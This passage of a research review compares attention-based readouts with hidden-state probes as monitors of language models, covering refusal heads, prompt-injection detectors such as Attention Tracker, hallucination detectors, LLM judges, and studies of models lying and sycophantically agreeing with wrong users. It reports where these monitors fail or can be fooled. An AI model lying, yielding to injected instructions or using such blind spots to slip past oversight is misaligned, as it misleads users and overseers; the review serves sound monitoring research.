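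Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, do measure where heads attend, but without a question about harm. They use pairs of requests that differ in a single word, such as one about making a "bomb" and one about making a "model". Each head's score is the average of

$$A_{\text{harm}}(t) - A_{\text{neutral}}(t),$$

where $A(t)$ is the attention from the last token to the word that differs. Chu and colleagues call the heads with the highest scores "harmful detection heads".

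To check whether these heads matter, the researchers swapped the heads' outputs between the harmful and neutral requests and measured how strongly a later group of heads pushed the model towards refusing. In five of six models, putting the neutral outputs into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap between the runs, and putting the harmful outputs into the neutral run closed 39% to 71%. In Llama-3-8B the figures were 0.7% and 18%, so that model may refuse through a different mechanism.

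This is good evidence that the heads carry something that contributes to refusal, but it doesn't show that the contribution depends on where they attend. The words "bomb" and "model" have different value vectors, so the refusal could change even if the heads attended to both words equally. The query-patching experiments on filter heads avoid this problem.

It is also unclear whether the heads attend to harm or to distinctive words. "Bomb" is more distinctive than "model", so a head that attends to distinctive words would get a high score too. Testing pairs with a harmless but unusual word, such as "trombone", would separate the two explanations. Chu and colleagues used the heads to explain and strengthen refusal, not as a detector. A detector would also have to handle requests whose harm comes from how ordinary words combine, which may contain no single word to attend to.

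Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They trained separate probes on what the attention and the MLP in each layer add to the residual stream. The MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector independently of the others. In all 36 models, probes on the attention outputs distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than probes on the MLP outputs, and the difference was largest in early layers. The researchers also measured how much each part raised the logits of words that begin refusals. In the tuned models, MLPs produced most of this increase, largely near the end of the network.

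Tuning strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal in all 18 pairs, but it did not consistently make harmfulness easier to decode, so base models already encode much of the information that a refusal would need. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a model could encode a request as harmful and still comply, and decoding harmfulness from the model would flag the request even without a refusal.

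However, Weng and colleagues use the outputs of the attention layers, not where their heads attend. A head could spread its attention evenly over a request and still collect evidence of harm from the values at every word. Its attention weights would then favor no part of the request, although a probe on its output would work well.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) supports part of this account, since it also found that the output of several attention heads depends on whether the request is harmful. But it found that the MLPs push towards refusal about equally on harmful and harmless requests, whereas Weng and colleagues found a clearly stronger push on harmful ones.

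A head can be important for refusal while attending to nothing harmful. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studies models that can write out reasoning before they answer. With reasoning switched off, the prompt contains a pair of markers with nothing between them, and some heads attend strongly to this empty span when the request is harmful. Disabling these heads reduced refusals more than disabling random heads did, yet a monitor that highlighted the text they attend to would highlight formatting. Other heads suppress refusal, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) traces a loss of refusal at the end of a model's reasoning to a small number of them. Choosing heads for their effect on refusal is therefore a poor way to find heads that attend to harmful content.

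A direct test would not be hard to run. An experimenter could mix a few harmful requests into a list of harmless ones, ask the model which are harmful, and count how often the filter heads attend to the harmful ones. As controls, the experimenter could ask which requests are harmless and include lists with no harmful requests.

### Injected instructions

Attention-based detection has been most successful with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document, email or web page for a model to read. Hung, Ko and colleagues introduced the main method in *Attention Tracker* (2024). They observed that when a text contains an injection, the last token's attention in certain heads shifts from the user's request to the text. They called this the distraction effect.

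Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe the score that the published code computes. If $A(I)$ is a head's attention to the user's instruction and $A(D)$ its attention to the outside text, the head's focus score is

$$F = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)} .$$

A head that gives 20% of its attention to the instruction and 10% to the text has a score $F$ of 0.67. If an injection changes these shares to 5% and 25%, the score falls to 0.17. The method averages $F$ over selected heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. It selects heads using a small set of artificial examples, keeping those whose average score on clean texts minus four standard deviations exceeds their average on injected texts plus four standard deviations.

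Kawasaki and Lee retested the method on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.97 on short prompts and 0.89 on emails. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read long outputs from their tools, it was 0.57, hardly better than guessing, and the scores for clean and injected texts largely overlapped. A long tool output has many tokens to attract attention, so the focus score can be low even without an attack.

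The direction of the shift also changed. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during AgentDojo attacks, not less. The original method discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee instead trained a linear classifier on the focus scores of all heads. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo, compared with 0.62 for the original method with heads chosen on the same data. But they had only 51 AgentDojo examples, and classifiers trained on the other three benchmarks scored no higher than 0.65 on AgentDojo, so the weights learned in one setting transferred poorly to another.

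Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, used newer models and separated whether a text contains an injection from whether the model follows it, which most tests combine. For each model they collected 2,000 texts with injections and 1,000 without, and recorded whether the model followed the injected instruction. The table gives the AUROC for telling the injections that were followed, and those that were not, from the clean texts. PIShield and the exposure probe are both trained on hidden states, PIShield to recognise injected text and the exposure probe to predict whether an agent has just encountered an injection.

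| Detector | Qwen3.6-35B, followed | Qwen3.6-35B, not followed | Gemma-4-26B, followed | Gemma-4-26B, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Attention Tracker is the best of the three when the injection works and much weaker when it fails. PIShield does better on injections that fail than on those that work. Gupta and Tembey suggest that attention at the last token reflects which text is shaping the response, while a probe trained to detect whether an injection is present responds most to blatant ones, which the model is also more likely to reject. The exposure probe also does better on successful injections, even though it reads hidden states, so the difference isn't simply between attention and probes.

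These results are correlations, and successful injections may differ from failed ones in length or wording. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that succeeded, all based on one template. These versions make up 41% of the successes for Gemma but only 7% for Qwen. Since Attention Tracker shows the same pattern in both models, the template probably isn't the main explanation.

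Attention Tracker differs from an evaluative readout because it doesn't prompt the model to judge whether the text is malicious. It measures where the heads attend while the model prepares to carry out the user's task, so the focus score is an attention statistic. The method also requires the monitor to know in advance which tokens are the user's instruction and which are outside text. It doesn't show where in the outside text the injection is.

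The score also does not separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. If a user asks a model to deal with an email, and the email contains a request to reply in French, a helpful model may well attend to that request and follow it. The focus score could fall just as it does in an attack. A model that recognises an injection and ignores it may keep its attention on the user's task, so the score would look normal even though the model had correctly judged the text to be an injection.

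## Comparisons with probes on hidden states

Studies of hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported, have compared attention and hidden states in more detail than the prompt-injection tests did. Most predict whether a model's own answer is right, and several test both signals on the same answers.

### How a linear probe is trained

A linear probe learns its direction $w$ from labelled texts, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical recipe. If $h_i$ is the hidden state at the last token of a text, the probe's probability that the text's yes-or-no label $y_i$ is 1 is $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$. The experimenters find the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

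$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, and the experimenters choose its strength $\alpha$ using a separate validation set.

The penalty and the separate data are necessary because hidden states are so long. In Llama-3.1-8B each one has 4,096 numbers, so a probe can almost always separate a few hundred training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random, and only its score on new texts is informative.

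A useful check is to train the same probe on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* did this with the attention probe that predicts DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe's accuracy was 88.0% with real labels and 28.2% with random ones, which is close to chance for four options. A linear probe on the same model reached only 31.9% with the real labels. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be in the hidden states but spread over tokens in a way the probe can't use.

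A probe learns whatever in the hidden states correlates with its labels, so a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may detect easy questions instead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to what the prompt alone reveals. For predicting whether an answer was correct, they added at most about three points. For predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, they added 7.4 points over a classifier that used only the prompt's words. According to the paper, the model's own processing determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must encode that, whereas correctness also depends on the world and the hidden states need not encode it.

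Two signals can predict correctness about equally well and still contain different information. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the simpler features raised the score by about 0.05. The first combined probe didn't show this gain because it gave almost no weight to the handful of simple features alongside 24,576 hidden-state numbers.

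### Near-perfect scores

Some probes score so well that the data deserve a closer look. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tests three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, quantized to four bits per weight. Each dataset has 400 items, half true and half false. The models only read the answers and didn't write them, so the task is closer to checking a passage for false statements than most hallucination research is. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three models. The attention score is the entropy of the last token's attention, averaged over heads, in the best of three layers.

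| Dataset | Source of the false items | Linear probe | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Wrong choices that resemble human errors | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 |
| FEVER | Claims that Wikipedia refutes | 0.921–0.960 | 0.580–0.686 |
| HaluEval-QA | Answers written by GPT-style models | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 |
| Synthetic facts | A wrong word in a simple statement | 0.998–1.000 | 0.639–0.774 |

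The scores on synthetic facts are probably inflated. Aiersilan built this dataset from 78 facts, such as the capitals of 30 countries, so its 400 items average about five per fact. The split into training and test data balances the labels but can put items about the same fact in both sets. A probe could therefore do well by recognising statements from its training data.

HaluEval-QA has a different problem. Its best attention scores come from the first layer, where each token's vector represents only that token, so a head there can't detect whether the supplied passage supports an answer. It can find an earlier copy of the answer's last word, or respond to differences in length or punctuation between human and generated answers. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant evidence when the passage supports the answer, but word matching would give the same result.

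The scores on TruthfulQA and FEVER are more believable. Probe scores rise through the early layers and level off around the middle of the network or later, so the last word alone doesn't explain them. But the comparison doesn't include a classifier that sees only the text, and Aiersilan didn't test a probe trained on one dataset on another. The reported scores also come from the best of about 30 layers, with around 80 test items per dataset, so chance may have raised them.

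### The Lookback Lens

The best-known attention statistic for hallucination comes from Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*. They wanted to catch a model that has the right information in its prompt and still writes something the prompt doesn't support. For each head, they compare the average attention weight on the prompt's tokens, $\bar a_{\text{context}}$, with the average weight on the tokens the model has written so far, $\bar a_{\text{new}}$:

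$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{context}}}{\bar a_{\text{context}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}} .$$

They average the ratio over a stretch of the answer and train a logistic classifier on the averages from all heads.

The ratio depends on the answer's length as well as on how a head divides its attention. Suppose a head always gives half its attention to a 500-token prompt and half to the answer. The ratio is 0.04 after 20 tokens of the answer and 0.17 after 100. A classifier could exploit this if hallucinations tend to come early or late in an answer. *AggTruth* (2025) points out that the ratio covers the entire prompt, including the system prompt and the question, so it may change when those do.

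Chuang and colleagues compared the Lookback Lens with classifiers on the hidden states of the same model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of the model's answers and summaries. In one setting, each example was either fully supported or fully unsupported. In the other, the detector classified windows of eight tokens and was not told where the errors began. The table gives AUROC, and the hidden states are from layer 28.

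| Setting | Trained on | Lookback Lens, same task | Hidden states, same task | Lookback Lens, other task | Hidden states, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Marked spans | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Windows | Questions | 0.871 | 0.973 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Windows | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

Attention and hidden states predict about equally well on marked spans. On windows, hidden-state probes score much higher than attention probes on the task they were trained on, but lower on the other task. Oddly, the hidden-state probes also score higher on windows than on marked spans, though windows should be harder. If windows from the same answer ended up in both the training and test halves, a probe could have learned to recognise the answer. Chuang and colleagues describe the hidden-state classifiers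 as overfitted, which fits the large drop on the other task.

Each classifier also guided the model's writing by choosing among eight continuations that the model proposed at a time. On a new set of news articles, the share of fully supported summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6% with the Lookback Lens. With hidden states, it was 48.9% or lower. This is good evidence that a classifier using simple attention features can transfer better than a probe with thousands of inputs.

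### Four signals from one model

Hidden states had the advantage in a more recent comparison. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) predicted whether Qwen3.5-9B had answered a question correctly, using hidden states, token probabilities, the size and effect of each layer's contribution to the residual stream, and attention statistics. The attention statistics were the entropy and total of each head's attention between the passage, the question and the answer.

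Liu and colleagues trained on three sets of questions that each take several facts to answer. They tested on new questions from the same sets, then on three unfamiliar sets. The results below are AUROC scores for the tests in which the model had supporting passages. SAPLMA is a simple hidden-state probe from earlier work, and the "hidden-state network" is a larger classifier that they trained on hidden states alone.

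| Detector | Familiar sets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the text only | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.777 | 0.814 |
| SAPLMA | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Hidden-state network | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.880 | 0.910 |
| Three signals, no hidden states | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.854 | 0.891 |
| All four signals | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

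SAPLMA beats the Lookback Lens in every column, and combining all four signals beats both. But most of the improvement over SAPLMA comes from the better classifier, since the network using only hidden states reaches 0.929 on the familiar sets. The other three signals add about 0.02 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA and less than 0.01 elsewhere.

On the familiar sets, a classifier given only the words of the question, passage and answer beats both the Lookback Lens and SAPLMA, partly because the three sets differ in difficulty. Qwen3.5-9B answers about 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and 90% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 52% of those from MuSiQue. A detector that recognised only which set a question came from would score about 0.77 on the three together. Within MuSiQue, the hidden-state advantage remains, but the scores are lower than on the three sets combined. The Lookback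 Lens scores 0.755, SAPLMA 0.819 and the four signals 0.874.

### Why combining them adds so little

Each of the weaker signals is right on a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector gets wrong. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the signals complement each other, but random guessing would be right on half of these answers, so the detectors evidently share many of their errors.

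An invented example shows why such corrections are hard to use. Out of 1,000 answers, a hidden-state detector misjudges 100 and an attention detector misjudges 150. They are both wrong on 60 answers, so only the hidden-state detector is wrong on 40 and only the attention detector is wrong on 90. The hidden-state detector is therefore right on 90 of the 130 answers where they disagree. Without more information about which detector to trust on a given answer, the best policy is to always follow the hidden-state detector, which means losing the 40 corrections.

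Liu and colleagues' classifier uses the weaker signals mainly when the decision is close. Replacing the attention features with their averages changed 6.5% of its decisions on the familiar sets, and the original decision was right in 81% of those cases. Replacing the hidden states changed 67% of the decisions.

The attention features mostly indicate whether the answer appears word for word in the passage, which is a good guide to correctness when the passage is reliable. On Natural Questions, however, giving the model a passage lowered its accuracy from 42.7% to 32.5%, and 45% of its wrong answers appeared in the passage. When an answer was in the passage but wrong, decisions that depended on attention were right only 11% of the time on the familiar sets and never on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. A monitor built on these features would approve a false claim that the model copied from a bad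 source.

No small group of heads accounts for the attention signal. The eight most influential heads contributed 8.6% of the total influence, compared with 6.3% if all heads had contributed equally, and removing their features had no more effect than removing those of eight random heads. By contrast, disabling 79 filter heads removed nearly all of the model's ability to pick an item. The two methods probably use different information, even though both read attention weights.

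The ranking also depends on the model. In Gemma 4, the Lookback Lens scored 0.948 on the familiar sets, ahead of the four signals at 0.935 and SAPLMA at 0.908. When Liu and colleagues replaced the supporting passages with ones from a real search system and kept the questions whose answers were hard to grade, the Lookback Lens fell to 0.745 and SAPLMA to 0.806, while the four signals fell only to 0.911.

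### Sharp attention and correct answers

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that answer questions about images. It found almost no correlation between correctness and sharply focused attention, which people often treat as a sign that a model is reliable. Over 3,090 examples, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with the entropy of the attention over the image and 0.001 with the number of separate regions that received attention.

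In one example, PaliGemma concentrates its attention on a single region of the image but wrongly answers that a dog isn't wearing a collar. Attention still matters to what these models do, because hiding the 30% of the image that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. It helps the model gather information, but how concentrated it is doesn't show whether the model will interpret that information correctly.

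A trained classifier made better use of the attention, reaching an AUROC of 0.725 with features from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, but a probe on one layer's hidden states reached 0.956. The probe's score is for POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. If a model's errors on such questions are mostly false claims that an object is there, a probe can score well partly by detecting that the model is about to say yes. In PaliGemma, the probe score on POPE was only 0.738, and on a general set of image questions the model's output confidence did better than the probe, 0.892 to 0.795.

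Mann and colleagues measured how sharply the attention was concentrated, but their main tests didn't measure whether it was on the right object. An attention readout reports only where the attention lands, so their finding is more a warning about using sharpness as a measure of confidence than a test of the readout.

### When attention adds something

The value of attention also depends on the task. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) presents Gnosis, a small network that predicts whether an answer is correct from the final layer's hidden states and shrunken copies of the attention maps. For Qwen3-1.7B, Ghasemabadi and Niu also trained one version on the hidden states alone and one on the attention maps alone.

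| Input | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Detectors that use attention do as well as those that use hidden states when the model writes out long reasoning, but much worse on short factual questions. This makes sense if attention maps mainly reflect how coherent a chain of reasoning is. They may also reflect the length of the answer, and a model that is stuck on a problem may write more, so a detector that uses only the length would be a useful comparison.

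The classifier's design matters as much as the choice of signal. On mathematics, a simple network that averaged hidden states over all tokens scored 0.82, ten points below the full hidden-state version. Using attention from only the first and last layers lowered the attention score from 0.92 to 0.64. Differences between classifiers could therefore explain a gap of four or five points between attention and hidden states, as in the Qwen results of Liu and colleagues.

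Attention has a clearer advantage when a detector has to work on a model it wasn't trained on. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) aimed to build a monitor that developers could use on a new model without labelling new data. They trained on five models and tested on a sixth, holding out each model in turn. LEMON's average AUROC for detecting hallucinations was 0.694, compared with 0.514 for a hidden-state probe. LEMON also uses token probabilities, and without them its average fell to 0.656.

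The probe was unlikely to do well in this test because the hundredth number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the hundredth in another's, and the probe only padded the shorter vectors to a common length. Heads in the same position don't correspond between models either. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04 on one hallucinated word. LEMON avoids this problem because its score doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. An attention readout would need its own solution, such as repeating the search for filter heads in each new model.

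### The missing three-way test

Almost all of these detectors use attention statistics from prompts that don't include a question such as "Which of the above statements are false?" Their results therefore don't show how a readout taken after such a question would compare with a probe. The failure-attribution study did include a question of this kind, and its probe usually beat grafting, but it didn't report the accuracy of the attention vote itself.

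A fair test would compare an attention readout, a probe and a verbal answer using the same texts, labels, heads and layers. All three could come from a single run of the model on a passage of lettered sentences, followed by the question and "Answer:". The attention readout is how much the filter heads attend from the final colon to each sentence. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of each sentence, from the layers that contain the filter heads. The verbal answer is the probability of each sentence's letter as the next token.

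The probe and the attention readout are more closely related than they look. A head computes a sentence's key by multiplying its hidden state $h_i$ by the key matrix $W_K$. If we leave out the position encoding and the model's rescaling of $h_i$, the sentence's score before softmax is

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot W_K h_i}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{(W_K^{\top} q) \cdot h_i}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

The attention score is a linear probe with the direction $w = W_K^{\top} q / \sqrt{d}$, where the weights come from the question instead of from labels. A trained probe can use any direction, including this one, so with enough labels it should do at least as well as any single head on texts like those it was trained on. We would therefore learn very little if the probe did better on such texts. The comparison is informative on unfamiliar texts and on sentences that the model itself misjudges.

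A second probe, trained on the keys $W_K h_i$, would help explain any gap in performance between the head's own score and the probe on $h_i$. If the second probe does much better than the head's score, the keys contain information that the score misses with this question. If it does much worse than the probe on $h_i$, the head's key matrix has discarded useful information.

The passages need to include false claims that are often repeated and true claims that sound unlikely. They also need to include both planted mistakes and ones that models made naturally, and many passages should contain nothing false. No fact should appear in both the training data and the test data. Each sentence needs one label for whether it is true and another for whether the model judges it true when asked about it alone, in several wordings. The second label favours the verbal readout because it comes from verbal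 answers, so it is worth repeating part of the test with interventions on the attention heads.

The controls are easy to run by comparison. They include a classifier that sees only the words, the same heads after an unrelated question, random heads from the same layers, and a probe trained on shuffled labels. The comparison should also include attention statistics from the passage without any question, to show what the question adds.

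Finding the false sentence in a passage and deciding whether the passage has one need separate metrics. For finding it, the metric is how often the top-ranked sentence is false among passages that contain a false sentence. For deciding whether there is one, the metric is the AUROC of the top sentence's score for distinguishing those passages from clean ones, computed with raw scores as well as attention weights because of the no-match problem.

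The test also has to be large enough. If, in 20% of passages, one readout finds the false sentence and the other misses it, 1,000 passages give a margin of error of about three percentage points on the difference in their accuracy. With 63 passages, the size of the short test set in the failure-attribution study, the margin would be 11 points.

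## When the model's answer and its internal signals disagree

A monitor is most useful when a model's written answer is wrong or insincere and the model has computed something better. Routine requests can produce such answers. In its main experiment, *Knowing but Not Correcting* tested eight models on 300 false claims, both alone and inside a task whose instructions discouraged unsolicited comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. The experimenters tried up to ten versions of the task per claim, so the effect of a single request may be smaller.

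The experimenters looked at 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they appeared alone but not when they appeared inside a task. Compared with the claim alone, the claim inside a task received about 0.6 times as much attention in the early layers and 2 to 2.3 times as much in the late layers. The extra text in the prompt could explain the decrease in the early layers, but not the increase in the late ones. The hidden states of the two versions had already separated by the late layers, so the model seems to attend most to the false claim after it has settled on not correcting it. A monitor that read this late attention might correctly flag the false claim, but the attention did not change what the model wrote.

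### Whether attention explains an answer

In 2019 researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out two conditions that a faithful explanation should meet:

1. The weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, such as how much the output changes when an experimenter deletes a word.
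2. If the attention had gone to different words, the output should have been different.

They mostly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and were common before transformers took over. An attention layer on top gives each word's hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$ and computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a trained vector.

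The models did badly on the first condition. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the output's sensitivity to each word was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.65 when a simpler network processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suggest that in a BiLSTM the hidden state at one word contains information about the others, so attention to a word isn't attention to that word alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this part of the argument in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). This mixing matters less for an attention readout, which needs the last token of a sentence to represent the whole sentence.

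The dispute was about the second condition. Jain and Wallace kept each trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. They often succeeded. In one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and got essentially the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the network learned to compute attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand breaks their link to the rest of the model. They also argue that finding another possible explanation does not make the original one false. The formula shows why alternatives are easy to find in a yes-or-no task. If $\theta \cdot h_t$ is about the same for every word, any weights that sum to one give about the same output.

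Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran fairer tests. Some tasks barely needed attention. With equal weights on every word, a news classifier scored 0.960 instead of 0.964 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Changing the attention in such a model can't reveal much. They also trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. The models succeeded, though their attention moved less far than in Jain and Wallace's search, which chose new weights for each text separately. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation, it scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. The original attention therefore contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four tasks, however, the imitator's weights did as well as the original's.

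Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They trained models to imitate another model's predictions while attending differently, and they conclude that these models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. This makes sense because those tasks depend more on finding a particular piece of text.

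Picking an item from a list is also that kind of task. Sharma and colleagues moved a query from one prompt to another and let the model compute the new attention from it, and the answer usually changed to match. This is close to a fair test of Jain and Wallace's second condition, and the filter heads pass it for categories of objects. Nobody has run the test for truth. Even a pass would only show that attention explains the answer the model gives, and a monitor needs a signal that can contradict that answer.

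### What a causal test leaves open

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe can decode some information from a model, that changing an internal component changes the model's verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. The paper's experiments establish the first two claims but not the third.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a test that set the output of single attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B to zero at the last token. Zeroing only a few of the 84 heads in three layers made the model noticeably worse at lying. But zeroing a head removes everything it copies, so the drop doesn't depend only on where the head attended, which might be the instruction to lie, the true answer or a formatting token.

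*The Point of No Return* (2026) patched a small set of attention heads with activations from honest runs. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this made a sentence committing the model to a deception 58% less likely, while patching random heads made it 10% less likely. The paper also predicted these commitments from attention. The most useful features were mostly abrupt changes in attention at sentence boundaries, which don't identify anything false.

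### Wrong verdicts from AI judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 open-weight evaluators and tested 50 of them on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The scores below are average accuracy against human labels, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 0.483 |
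| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders of the answers | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the judge's hidden states | 0.846 |
| Same probe, with surface features removed | 0.686 |
| Same probe, with surface features removed and labels shuffled | 0.507 |

A rule that counts words closes most of the gap between 0.456 and 0.846, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a large store of hidden knowledge. The 0.686 that remains without surface features such as length, position and formatting is better evidence that the judges represent something about quality. On a subset where length was uninformative, the probe scored 0.684 and the verdict 0.482.

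These scores measure agreement with human labels, so they don't show what the judges concluded. A probe that read the judges' verdicts perfectly would score 0.456, the same as the verdicts themselves. The probe may have found information that the judges represented but didn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time.

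The judges' hidden states are also less useful on ordinary comparisons. Across eight benchmarks, the verdict averaged over both orders scored 0.625 and the probe scored 0.721, but most of the gain came from benchmarks where length predicts the label. The two were almost equal on JudgeBench, and the verdict was nearly three points better on a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The internal signal gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Monitoring the internal signal should therefore help most where a superficial feature misleads the model's answer.

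### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* comes closer to a test of faithfulness, because its probes learn to predict the model's own final answer instead of the correct one. To measure how far the written reasoning lags behind the model's internal signals, the researchers compared how quickly the probe and a monitor that reads the text became more accurate as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On these harder science questions, the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests the model was still working out its answer.

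In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These responses contained fewer than half as many moments of doubt or sudden insight per step as the rest. So even when a model writes more than it needs to, its expressions of uncertainty carry some information.

Part of the gap comes from the design of the comparison. The monitor could answer "N/A" if the text did not yet indicate a choice, which discouraged it from working out the answer itself. More importantly, on MMLU, forcing the model to answer immediately also revealed its choice early, when its unprompted reasoning did not yet show it. Nothing in this experiment encouraged DeepSeek-R1 to hide its choice, so the result favours asking a model directly over reading its reasoning, and gives little extra support to reading its internals.

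### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, can make its answer differ from what it has computed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the attention heads that respond to a user's false belief with those that respond to a false statement on its own. For each task in each model, Pandey ranks heads by how much the vector they write at the last token changes between the false and correct versions, then takes a small top group. Across thirteen checkpoints from five companies, the two groups shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

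Pandey calls the comparison between true and false statements "factual lying", although the model isn't asserting anything there. In a separate test on seven models instructed to lie, the overlap with the sycophancy heads ranged from 25% to 74%.

When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help the model resist a mistaken user, but they can't be the only place where it represents truth, since it judged facts just as well without them. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false task, so we can learn little from that result. Because Pandey ranks heads by what they write, we can't tell from his results whether these heads attend to the false statement.

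In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) look at where heads attend. In their conversations, the model first answers a question correctly, and the user then says the answer doesn't seem right and asks whether the model is sure. Llama-3.2-3B switched to a wrong answer in 51.7% of these cases. Pushing selected heads away from the direction associated with switching lowered this to 25.0%. In Gemma-3-4B, the same method only lowered the rate from 40.7% to 34.4%.

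Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma whose outputs best predicted sycophancy with the 32 that predicted it worst. While the model wrote its second answer, the predictive heads attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, and the others spread their attention over the whole conversation. The researchers treat this as a correlation, which is sensible because the measurement includes attention from the apology itself, so some of the pattern may arise after the model has begun to give in.

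An attention readout can reflect social pressure instead of truth. Suppose a monitor uses a head's attention to identify false statements in a conversation, and the user has just questioned a true one. The head could attend to that statement because the user doubted it. Repeating the readout without the user's objection would reveal this, since the objection doesn't change which statements are false.

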